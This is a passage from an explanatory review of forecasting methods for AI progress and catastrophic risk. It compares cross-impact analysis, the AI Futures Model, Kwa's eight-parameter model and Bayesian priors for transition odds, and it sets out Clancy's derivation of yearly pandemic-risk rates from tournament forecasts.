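The 2.8% share also depends on how quickly uncertainty grows. The simulated experts had agreed on a spread 1.5 times as wide in 2050 as in 2025, but Ross's unexpected runs make it six times as wide. If the least confident scores start with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier paper, that standard deviation would reach 9 by 2050 on a scale that runs only from −3 to +3. For a score centred on zero, about three draws in four would then land on one of the two extremes. A share of 2.8% is small for so much randomness, and it may reflect how strongly the baseline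 table favours net zero more than the danger of high emissions. The paper has no full sensitivity analysis, so it's unclear how the share would change if uncertainty grew more slowly.

In the disequilibrium runs, 43% of periods end in an inconsistent scenario, and the average burden is 16.5. This is a shortfall of about 6.4 points per inconsistent period, more than twice the largest score that one factor can give another. Ross interprets this as the stress on the paths, and notes that the limit of seven changes prevents many periods from settling. A higher limit would lower both figures, so they partly depend on the modeller's choice of limit.

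Ross promotes this approach but is unusually blunt about its limits. Used honestly, Ross writes, such a model is "structured expert judgement stepped through time", suitable for exploration and stress tests. Unlike the models economists use to study change, it has no equations that anyone has checked against data. The share of runs in a given state is a count of simulated paths and should not be read as that state's probability. Ross also says that the ordinary standards of policy appraisal rule out presenting such results as a quantitative analysis of how a real economy adjusts.

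The list of factors also limits the method. Experts have time to score only a small table, and adding periods, shocks or regimes does not bring in a factor they left out. Ross hopes that simulated panels will make longer lists practical, but even a longer list will produce no war in Europe, for example, unless it includes a factor for one.

### Using probabilities after all

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues criticise cross-impact balance from the standpoint of safety engineering in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. Regulators of a nuclear waste site want conservative estimates, which may overstate a risk but must not understate it. An analysis that examines only the consistent scenarios ignores the risk in all the others. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, only three of 324 scenarios are consistent. Salo and colleagues also construct tables with no consistent scenario,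 including a three-factor table whose scores rise and fall in an orderly way.

Weimer-Jehle does not seem to have published a direct reply, but the 2009 paper contains part of an answer. A table with no consistent scenario still has a cycle, as the two-factor example does. This is a failure of the method if the goal is a short list of scenarios to plan for, but in a simulation of change over time it may be a real finding that, under these judgements, the world keeps swinging back and forth. Ross's paths also pass through many inconsistent scenarios, so the narrowness of the consistent set matters less there.

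The objection about risk is harder to answer. Ross accepts it, saying that the method provides neither probabilities for scenarios nor conservative bounds on risk. Salo and colleagues concede that the method need not lead to lax conclusions if analysts deliberately seek out the dangerous scenarios, and they consider the problem less serious when the stakes are low or the aim is mainly to learn. Roponen and Salo similarly concede that methods without probabilities are easy to use and well suited to exploration.

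In their alternative, each score is a cross-impact, the number by which one condition's probability is multiplied when another condition is known to hold. Suppose that progress has a 50% chance of being fast and rules a 40% chance of being strict, and that fast progress makes strict rules 1.5 times as likely, or 60%. Slow progress must then make them half as likely, or 20%, because the two cases have to average 40%. If an expert said that both fast and slow progress made strict rules more likely, the average would exceed 40%, and the method would detect the conflict. Salo and colleagues use optimisation to find the highest and lowest overall risk consistent with the experts' answers. Roponen and Salo's method produces one set of probabilities for all scenarios, even when some of the answers conflict, and they applied it to the Finnish Defence Forces' use of 3D printing.

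A multiplier of this kind is the same in both directions, which limits its use for simulating change. If fast progress makes strict rules 1.5 times as likely, strict rules must also make fast progress 1.5 times as likely, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. In the two-factor example, however, strict rules make fast progress less likely, and these opposing influences drive the cycle. The probabilities can describe which conditions tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other and is then reversed by it. A modeller could get round this by treating progress in 2030 and progress in 2035 as separate factors. But two factors at five dates would become ten factors with 1,024 scenarios, and the experts would again have to judge how likely each condition is at each date.

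## Deriving the changes from equations of AI progress

All the methods so far start with a list of scenarios and then look for rules for moving between them. Some AI forecasters instead write equations for continuously changing quantities that affect one another, such as computing power, research effort and the share of research that AI can do. The modeller never sets a probability of moving from Continued to Take-off. Some simulated worlds accelerate and others level off, and the modeller can label them afterwards by which thresholds they crossed and when.

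The equations describe a loop in which better AI does more of the work of AI research, and that research produces better AI. The loop is limited because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because experiments need computer chips as well as people or programs to run them.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 is an early model of this kind. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents its core as three production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each uses capital, labour, a level of automation, a measure of general productivity, and effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The outputs help determine how much capital, compute and automation the next step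 starts with.

Davidson estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do every task, and how much less would be enough for 20% of tasks. In his model, automation rises as the effective compute used for training grows from the lower amount to the higher one. Epoch AI's GATE model sets the training requirement in the same way, and also simulates how AI changes the wider economy and how those changes affect AI progress in turn.

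The Full Takeoff Model put AGI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings, while GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because compute and software have improved faster than Davidson expected.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its own model in December 2025. The modeller supplies yearly figures for the leading company's computing power and human staff. The model divides the compute in fixed proportions among training new AI, running experiments and running AI programmers. It then repeats the same calculation for each small step of simulated time.

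| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, E | E = C × S | Training compute times software efficiency |
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | An S-shaped curve in log E | Automation is quickest in the middle of the curve |
| Experiments completed, X | X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ)^(1/ρ) | Experiments need both compute (K) and coding labour (N) |
| Research effort, R | R = T × X | T is "research taste", the value gained from each experiment |
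| Growth of software efficiency | dS/dt = R × S^(1−β) | Progress gets harder as S rises, if β is above zero |

S increases in the last formula, which raises E in the first, and the loop repeats. The constant ρ sets how easily compute and coding labour can replace each other. Its median value is about −0.16, so more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over coding. The S-shaped curve levels off at 105%, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute, a milestone the project calls the Automated Coder. A company that had reached it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Before then, human coders concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI did half the tasks almost instantly, the model's formula would make total coding labour about 2.8 times as large. The model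 then takes roughly the square root, which gives 1.7, because many coders working in parallel don't finish proportionately sooner.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one in the top 0.1% has 3.7. AI's taste improves steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher it surpasses. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.

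The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without human help until it approaches physical limits. On the way it may pass artificial superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The same equations apply in every stage, and the stages are only names for the periods between milestones.

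Whether the third stage is explosive depends mainly on β, which sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and m, the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If taste is the only thing improving, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β), and each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, used median values of about 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If m were larger than β, each doubling would be quicker than the last.

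If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or a 1,000-fold speed-up, take 26 years when each is 20% longer than the one before, and a little over three years when each is 30% shorter. With Lifland's settings, doublings get shorter in 38% of simulated worlds, including 17% where each is at least 30% shorter than the last. In the remaining 62% of worlds, where doublings don't get shorter, taste alone does not produce an explosion, but growing compute and better coding still speed up progress. In the model, superintelligence has a 26% chance of following the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three.

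Such results rest partly on an assumption about how well millions of AI researchers could work at the same time. In a July 2026 report in *The future of AI*, Epoch AI concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research and development.

### One draw per world

The spread of outcomes comes from Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulation, the computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a range the forecaster has chosen, then runs the equations to the end of the scenario. These draws are the only random step, so the parameters determine the scenario's whole path.

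This makes the model resemble the single coin toss in the example of slow and fast years. A world that draws a high m keeps it, and no discovery or accident in 2029 can change that value. Progress can still slow down and speed up, but only where the equations or the input series cause this. Because m is fixed, runs with fast early progress also tend to have fast late progress. Among runs that reach the superhuman coder (the slightly more demanding milestone of the project's earlier model) in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink by about a third or more with each doubling, roughly twice the share among all runs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, doubts that the link is real. He suggests that a late start would leave huge amounts of compute available for whatever method finally worked, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

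Kokotajlo has also raised the possibility of giving new research paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend. This would add a transition probability, which the published model doesn't include.

A modeller can still assign states to the simulated paths. Since August 2026 the model's results have been expressed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, currently by about 15 points a year. The illustrative rule that labels each year Slowed, Continued or Take-off by the index's yearly rise therefore applies directly. Counting the transitions across thousands of runs gives probabilities to compare with an expert's guesses.

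### A parameter worth two decades

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled people's working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The forecasters guessed which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder and extended the trend until it reached that horizon.

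The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is as hard as the last. Ten doublings raise the horizon from two hours to about a working year. If each takes five months, all ten take just over four years. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take two years and nine months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. If each later one instead takes 10% more time, they take six years and eight months. The AI Futures Model counts doublings against effective compute instead of months, but the arithmetic is the same.

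In a February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa objects to this parameter in particular. He writes that changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, since nobody knows quite what it would mean for an AI to have a horizon of several years.

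The project's argument that successive doublings of the time horizon will get faster is theoretical. If AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, but a steady exponential never becomes infinite. The data support the argument less clearly. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which might be an early sign of the speedup, but Kokotajlo leaned against that reading in December 2025. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and companies had just begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, a boost they couldn't repeat indefinitely. Switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, moved his Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2034. An exponential with the faster recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

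Both arguments could be right, because a trend can be steady for years and still have to bend eventually. If both are right, the theory doesn't indicate when the trend will bend, and the date of automation depends mostly on that.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's alternative drops the time horizon, along with research taste as a separate skill. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and his has eight. It consists of two equations:

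S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of that research. The fraction L / (1 − f) expresses Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 50% of the work almost instantly, people can put twice as much labour into the rest, and if it does 99%, 100 times as much.

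Kwa assumes that horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, that AI never does quite 100% of the work, and that extra effort on one task can't make up for too little on another. He expects all three assumptions to push dates later. He gives the median date for 99% automation as "late 2032" in one place and "mid-2032" in another. By 2035, most simulated worlds have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

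That date depends largely on the exponent v. If AI does 50% of the work, multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises its share to 73%, and two further increases of the same factor raise it to 88% and then 95%. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and the share automated in January 2026 between 25% and 50%. At the midpoints of these ranges, reaching 99% requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software was improving about fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031.

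This calculation contains no feedback, yet its result is within about a year of the full model's. The acceleration from automated research therefore seems to do little more in the median world than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas and the slower growth of compute that Kwa assumes from 2029. One reason is that progress depends only weakly on labour in his equations. With an illustrative α of 0.2, automating 99% of the work multiplies labour by 100 but progress by only 2.5.

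Kwa warns that the model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and that his parameter values are educated guesses. He assumes the parameters vary independently. The model also leaves out research taste, so it can't show how quickly superintelligence would follow, which is the most disputed part of the AI Futures Model.

Kwa also chose a formula in which unlimited compute with a fixed staff would produce unlimited progress. Lifland thinks this is implausible, and the AI Futures Model avoids it. Kwa replies that it doesn't seem so implausible to him, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, which is too little to affect the results much.

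### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures forecasters publish the model's output alongside their personal forecasts, which adjust the model's results for what they think it leaves out. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
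|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because their milestones differ. An Automated Coder is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of 2025, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is considerably harder.

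The forecast moved later mostly because the model changed. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put superhuman coding in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The project attributes about two of these five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had inadvertently assumed that software progress never gets harder, and a programming error had inflated the effect of partial automation. Another year came from treating compute for experiments as a limit on progress, another from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the last from revised parameters. Slower-than-expected growth in horizons accounts for only about 0.6 years. Forecasters using the same data may therefore disagree by five years because their models differ.

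The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, this time because of new evidence. Kokotajlo (2026) gives four reasons. Three are a revised set of METR tasks, new models that kept to the faster trend, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time (down from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland). The fourth is a judgement he made after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three.

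*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) accepted much of the criticism of the time horizon. It added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift is 2, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the upper figure in a METR study of programmers, the date would be about a year later. In a time horizon forecast, the dispute over whether doublings speed up could matter far more than the same change.

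The other new method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

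### The November revision

The forecasts changed most sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

Their main reason was a study by METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

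They responded partly by running the existing model and keeping only the worlds in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining world, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The dates became later when they also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026, because the acceleration then had to begin earlier and grow more slowly. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

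Filtering is a sound way to learn from new data if the model has the right form. If it doesn't, the surviving worlds may match the observation only because extreme parameters make up for what the equations leave out, and their later paths can't be trusted. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods are a useful check because they don't all rely on the same equations, although they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic.

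Outsiders can't examine the most important part of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the estimate measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, and one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

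Naam objects to tests that a computer can mark as passed or failed, because they favour well-specified tasks. He points to records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, where horizons are far shorter than the forecasts imply. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and Naam's data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures in the same detail, so both could be accurate. But a Superhuman AI Researcher also has to do poorly specified work, so Naam's evidence counts more against its arrival in 2027 than against METR's estimate.

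### When the model assumes that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August and November 2026 assume that companies go as fast as they can. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with political or other non-technical causes, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. In August they decided that every forecast from then on would describe what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The model can't generate a new law, a treaty or a company's decision to stop, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

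They reasonably consider a forecast of this kind more informative than one that also guesses how much the world will slow down. A single date that combines technical and political guesses is hard to check, because a late arrival could mean that the research was harder than expected or that a government intervened. A government deciding whether to intervene also needs to know what would happen if it didn't. Lifland and colleagues use the November forecast to call for a pause, so they hope its central assumption will prove false.

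The assumption is a problem for readers who want to know what will actually happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that show how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, and a forecast for unrestrained progress covers only one of these. Leaving out the others matters more as forecasts become more alarming, because people are more likely to react if they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher next year than if they expect one in 2040.

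Kwa makes the same exception explicitly. He expects any reasonable model to predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, by which he means something like slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no new designs for AI systems, and companies finding nothing further worth scaling up. These are close to the causes of the slowdown in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario, and his equations don't include them either.

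The AI Futures Project's original model applied software improvements as soon as researchers found them. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, so an improvement takes effect only when the company trains a new model with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the project estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The project built this version for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario for an international agreement. The user still has to choose the policy and its dates before the run starts.

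A modeller could let the policy change during a run by adding a policy state with its own transition probabilities. The state could set how fast compute and staff grow, since both are already outside inputs. The equations would then determine how far AI research has been automated, and the degree of automation would set the probability that the policy changes at the next step.

A small example illustrates this, using invented policy rules and the midpoints of Kwa's ranges. AI does 37.5% of AI research in January 2026, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At the start of each year, the chance that governments cap compute is 2% if AI does less than 75% of the research and 20% if it does more. AI passes 75% by January 2028. A cap lasts three years, and each simulated world has at most one. Under a cap, researchers keep improving software with the chips they have, so effective compute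 doubles each year. This raises the index by about 4 points a year, below the 7-point threshold, so the year counts as Slowed.

In about 39% of simulated worlds, there is no cap, and AI starts doing 99% of the research in autumn 2031. The other 61% adopt a cap and reach that point in 2033. The average date is around the end of 2032, although no world reaches it then. A three-year cap causes a delay of only about two years because software keeps improving during the cap. If companies keep buying chips during the cap and can use all of them the day it ends, the delay for a cap that begins by 2030 falls to about one year.

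A modeller could refine the link, for instance by making a cap more likely after an accident or less likely when a rival country is ahead, but each refinement needs another probability. Measured trends give at least a rough guide to the 13-fold growth, but no comparable record exists for how often governments cap a technology that is about to do most of its own research. The equations reduce the number of probabilities that have to be guessed, but the political ones still depend on judgement.

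## Setting the numbers and finding which ones matter

Every model needs some numbers that nobody has measured, such as the yearly chance that governments cap AI development. Modellers can count how often similar changes happened in the past, convert a published forecast into yearly odds, or ask experts directly. Some also ask AI models to answer as experts would, or adjust the numbers until the simulation reproduces a historical record.

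### Counting past changes

The simplest estimate of the yearly chance of a change is the number of changes divided by the number of years in which one could have happened. If the world has spent four years in Continued without leaving, the estimate is 0/4, or zero. A model using that estimate would keep every simulated world in Continued forever, and four years without a change are poor evidence for that.

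Bayesian estimation avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a prior, a judgment of how plausible each value is before seeing the record. Under an even prior, every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After four years without a change, the mean estimate is then (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17% a year, and the 95% upper bound is 45%.

The whole 17% comes from the prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes the estimate as a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed frequency. The weight on the prior guess is a "pseudo-count" that expresses confidence in it, and the weight on the observed frequency is the number of real observations. An even prior counts as two observations at 50%. A modeller who trusts an expert's guess of 10% as much as 20 years of data would get 8.3% from the same four years.

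Adding states makes the prior matter more. With the even prior in *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* (2017), each unobserved move gets a mean probability of 1/(number of states + number of observations). In a three-state model, four years in Continued then give 14% to each of the two moves out, or 29% in total. Splitting a state in two would raise the total without any new evidence.

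*Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015) warns that an even prior can cause serious errors in systems that seldom change state. Even with a record equivalent to a million steps, the even prior gave positive probabilities to moves that were impossible in the true matrix. A prior that leaves unobserved moves at zero worked much better in that test, but it would be a bad choice for AI, since it would rule out Take-off simply because it has never happened.

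Counting past transitions works best when there are many histories. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) sorts governments into 21 states, from full autocracy to full democracy, and estimates the yearly probability of moving between them from the records of 193 countries between 1800 and 2018. The records average 89 years each, about 17,000 country-years in total, but some moves were still so rare that Klimm needed a prior. In the resulting chain, a full autocracy takes a median of 69 years to become a democracy, and a full democracy takes a median of 244 years to become an autocracy, which is longer than the period the data cover.

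Klimm tested the Markov property by comparing chains with memories of one to seven years, and the one-year chain described the data best. Removing the collapse of the Soviet Union from the record made little difference. But the forecast depends on the past two centuries being representative of the future, and no test on past data can establish that. Because AI has only one history, a modeller could add the histories of other technologies, but would have to decide which ones are similar enough to include.

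*Imprecise Transition Matrices for Markov Cohort Models* (Iskandar, 2026) proposes keeping every matrix compatible with the evidence and reporting the lowest and highest results. In a common version of this method, if no change occurs in four years, the yearly chance of change could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. Iskandar applied the method to an operation that closes a small hole in the heart after an unexplained stroke. The matrix estimated directly from the data slightly favoured the operation on cost and benefit, but the full range included matrices that counted against it.

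### Converting a forecast into yearly odds

Published forecasts usually give the chance of an event by a certain date. Suppose forecasters put the chance of Take-off by year 10 at 53%. If the yearly probability q is constant, then (1 − q)^10 = 0.47, so q is about 7.3%. That rate implies a 31.5% chance by year 5.

The three-state example also has 53% of worlds in Take-off by year 10, but it has 35.1% by year 5, because its overall odds of entering Take-off fall over time. In the version where the odds rise with every year of progress, assuming a constant annual rate overestimates the year-5 share instead of underestimating it. That version has 70.7% of worlds in Take-off by year 10, which converts to 11.6% a year and implies 45.9% by year 5, but the model produces 38.1%.

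The converted rate of 7.3% also averages over states, because it is the chance that a world enters Take-off from either Slowed or Continued. If a modeller applied it only to the move from Continued, only 43% of worlds would be in Take-off by year 10. One forecast gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine the six unknowns in the three-state matrix.

Forecasts for several dates give the modeller more equations. Values of 35.1% by year 5 and 53.1% by year 10 imply an annual rate of 8.3% for the first five years and 6.3% for the next five. These rates match the example much more closely, but they still don't distinguish Slowed from Continued.

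### Asking for conditional odds

Experts can supply the missing detail if the question includes the starting state: "Suppose 2029 is a Continued year. What is the chance that 2030 is a Take-off year?" Without the first sentence, experts would mix in their beliefs about the state in 2029. In the three-state example, the answer to the conditional question is always 10%, while the chance of being in Take-off in year 5 is 35.1%.

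People answering such questions tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, and overestimate the probability of outcomes they can picture vividly. When a question is conditional, they may also fail to assume the condition fully, which Carlsmith worried about with his six steps to catastrophe.

Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, reduces some of these errors. Interviewers can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, and collect each expert's answers privately before any discussion. They can include questions with known answers to find out whose ranges are too narrow. They can also show experts what their answers imply. For example, the illustrative matrix puts 53% of worlds in Take-off by year 10. An expert who supplied that matrix and is surprised by the result has to revise either the matrix or the forecast.

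The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used several of these methods. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, revised them after discussion with their own group and again after debate with the other group, and could revise them once more after seeing other teams' arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

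The answers still showed a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so a pessimist probably gives answers that are too high across separate questions, or an optimist gives answers that are too low. A modeller can preserve this correlation by using one expert's whole matrix for each simulated world, instead of drawing each probability from a different expert.

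Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have known answers so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports using medians in a model. Individuals did no better than a rule that assumed no change. Participants underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

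### From a tournament to a yearly rate

Clancy (2024) gives the fullest worked example of turning such answers into yearly odds in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, an updated version of the 2023 study that assumed a constant chance of leaving the present era. He asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. He calls the period after they gain this ability the "time of perils", using the term more narrowly than Arepo does. His model uses the extra yearly chance of dying from an engineered pandemic during that period, which he derives separately from the answers of superforecasters and of 14 biosecurity experts.

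| Stage of the calculation | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of people by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.25%, 1.5%, 4% | 1.22%, 8%, 10.25% |
| Chance that the present era ends by 2100 | 3.65% | 30.1% |
| The same pandemic forecasts if the era continues | 0.25%, 1.52%, 4.16% | 1.26%, 9.06%, 14.62% |
| Yearly pandemic rate before the time of perils | 0.04% | 0.18% |
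| Yearly pandemic rate during it | 0.08%, from 2038 | 0.58%, from 2037 |
| Yearly chance of extinction during it | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Extra yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |

The first adjustment accounts for the chance that the present era ends by 2100. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 may give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 for that reason alone, but the model needs the chance of a pandemic in a world that has not been transformed. Clancy therefore estimated the chance each group gave to the era ending by 2100. He added the chance of extinction from causes other than pandemics to the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in at least one year, which he treated as a sign of transformative AI. The sum was 0.9% + 2.75% for superforecasters and 5.1% + 25% for experts. The 25% came from AI specialists, so the expert total combines the views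 of different people.

He then divided each pandemic forecast by the chance that the era would still be continuing at the forecast date, which raised the experts' forecast from 10.25% to 14.62%. This overcorrects because it assumes that no pandemic happens in any scenario where the era ends before 2100. But a pandemic in 2040 could precede transformative AI in 2080. If both events have constant yearly odds, the adjusted figure is about 12%.

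Clancy converted the 2030 forecast into a yearly rate for the years before the time of perils. For experts, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0126)^(1/7), or 0.18% a year. The later rate depends on when the time of perils begins, and the tournament had no question about that. The rest of the risk up to 2050 has to fit into the years after the start, so a later start means a higher rate. The experts' forecasts imply 0.41% a year for a start in 2030, 0.53% for 2037 and 1.1% for 2045. Clancy preferred cautious figures that overstated the danger, but avoided start dates at which a small shift would change the rate sharply. His text gives the experts' rate as 0.53%, but his tables use 0.58%, which raises the final figure by about 5%.

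The last stage converts the yearly rate of pandemics into a yearly chance of death. Clancy split the rate by severity, using separate forecasts of pandemics that kill 10% of humanity and pandemics that kill everyone. He assumed that pandemics killing 1% to 10% of people kill 2% on average, that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%, and that engineered extinction is impossible before the time of perils. Under the experts' forecasts, the yearly chance of death rises from 0.0075% to 0.0460%, an increase of 0.0385 percentage points. Extinction accounts for more than half of that increase, so the result depends heavily on a median forecast from 14 people of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

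Clancy keeps the higher pandemic rate throughout the present era, although the experts' forecasts imply that it falls to about 0.13% a year after 2050. Keeping it at 0.58% puts the chance of a pandemic by 2100 at about 32%, more than twice their adjusted forecast. He defends this as another cautious choice because it reduces the estimated benefits of science.

### A 2% chance of leaving the present era

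For the yearly chance that the present era ends, Clancy set the tournament aside. Its answers implied between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, which he thought too low, partly because the era could end in ways the questions didn't cover. He added three other estimates:

- The first is 1.6% a year for transformative AI. Panellists for an Open Philanthropy essay contest had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, and 1.6% a year gives roughly the middle of that range.
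- The second is 0.08% a year for extinction from other causes, based on Ord's estimates for this century.
- The third is 0.3% a year for a major economic break, since one study found only one such break since the Industrial Revolution, which Clancy dates to 1700.

The total is just under 2%. Its largest part is the midpoint of a wide range of opinions. The 0.3% comes from one event in about 300 years, and a uniform prior would raise it to about 0.7%.

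At 2% a year, the era has a 79% chance of ending by 2100, far above the 3.65% and 30.1% Clancy used to interpret the pandemic forecasts. He was right to use the forecasters' own odds at that stage, because he was trying to recover their beliefs. But the finished model combines their view of pandemics with a much more dramatic view of AI, and few of the forecasters may have held both. Clancy regards 2% as cautious, because it gives less weight to the distant future and so strengthens the case for pausing science.

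He thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks themselves. Another is an earlier forecasting exercise on biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, in which the experts' lowest estimates added up to 1.2 attacks and their highest to 5.4, while apparently only one occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's later results add little support for his view. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to views about long-run risk.

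### Changing one number at a time

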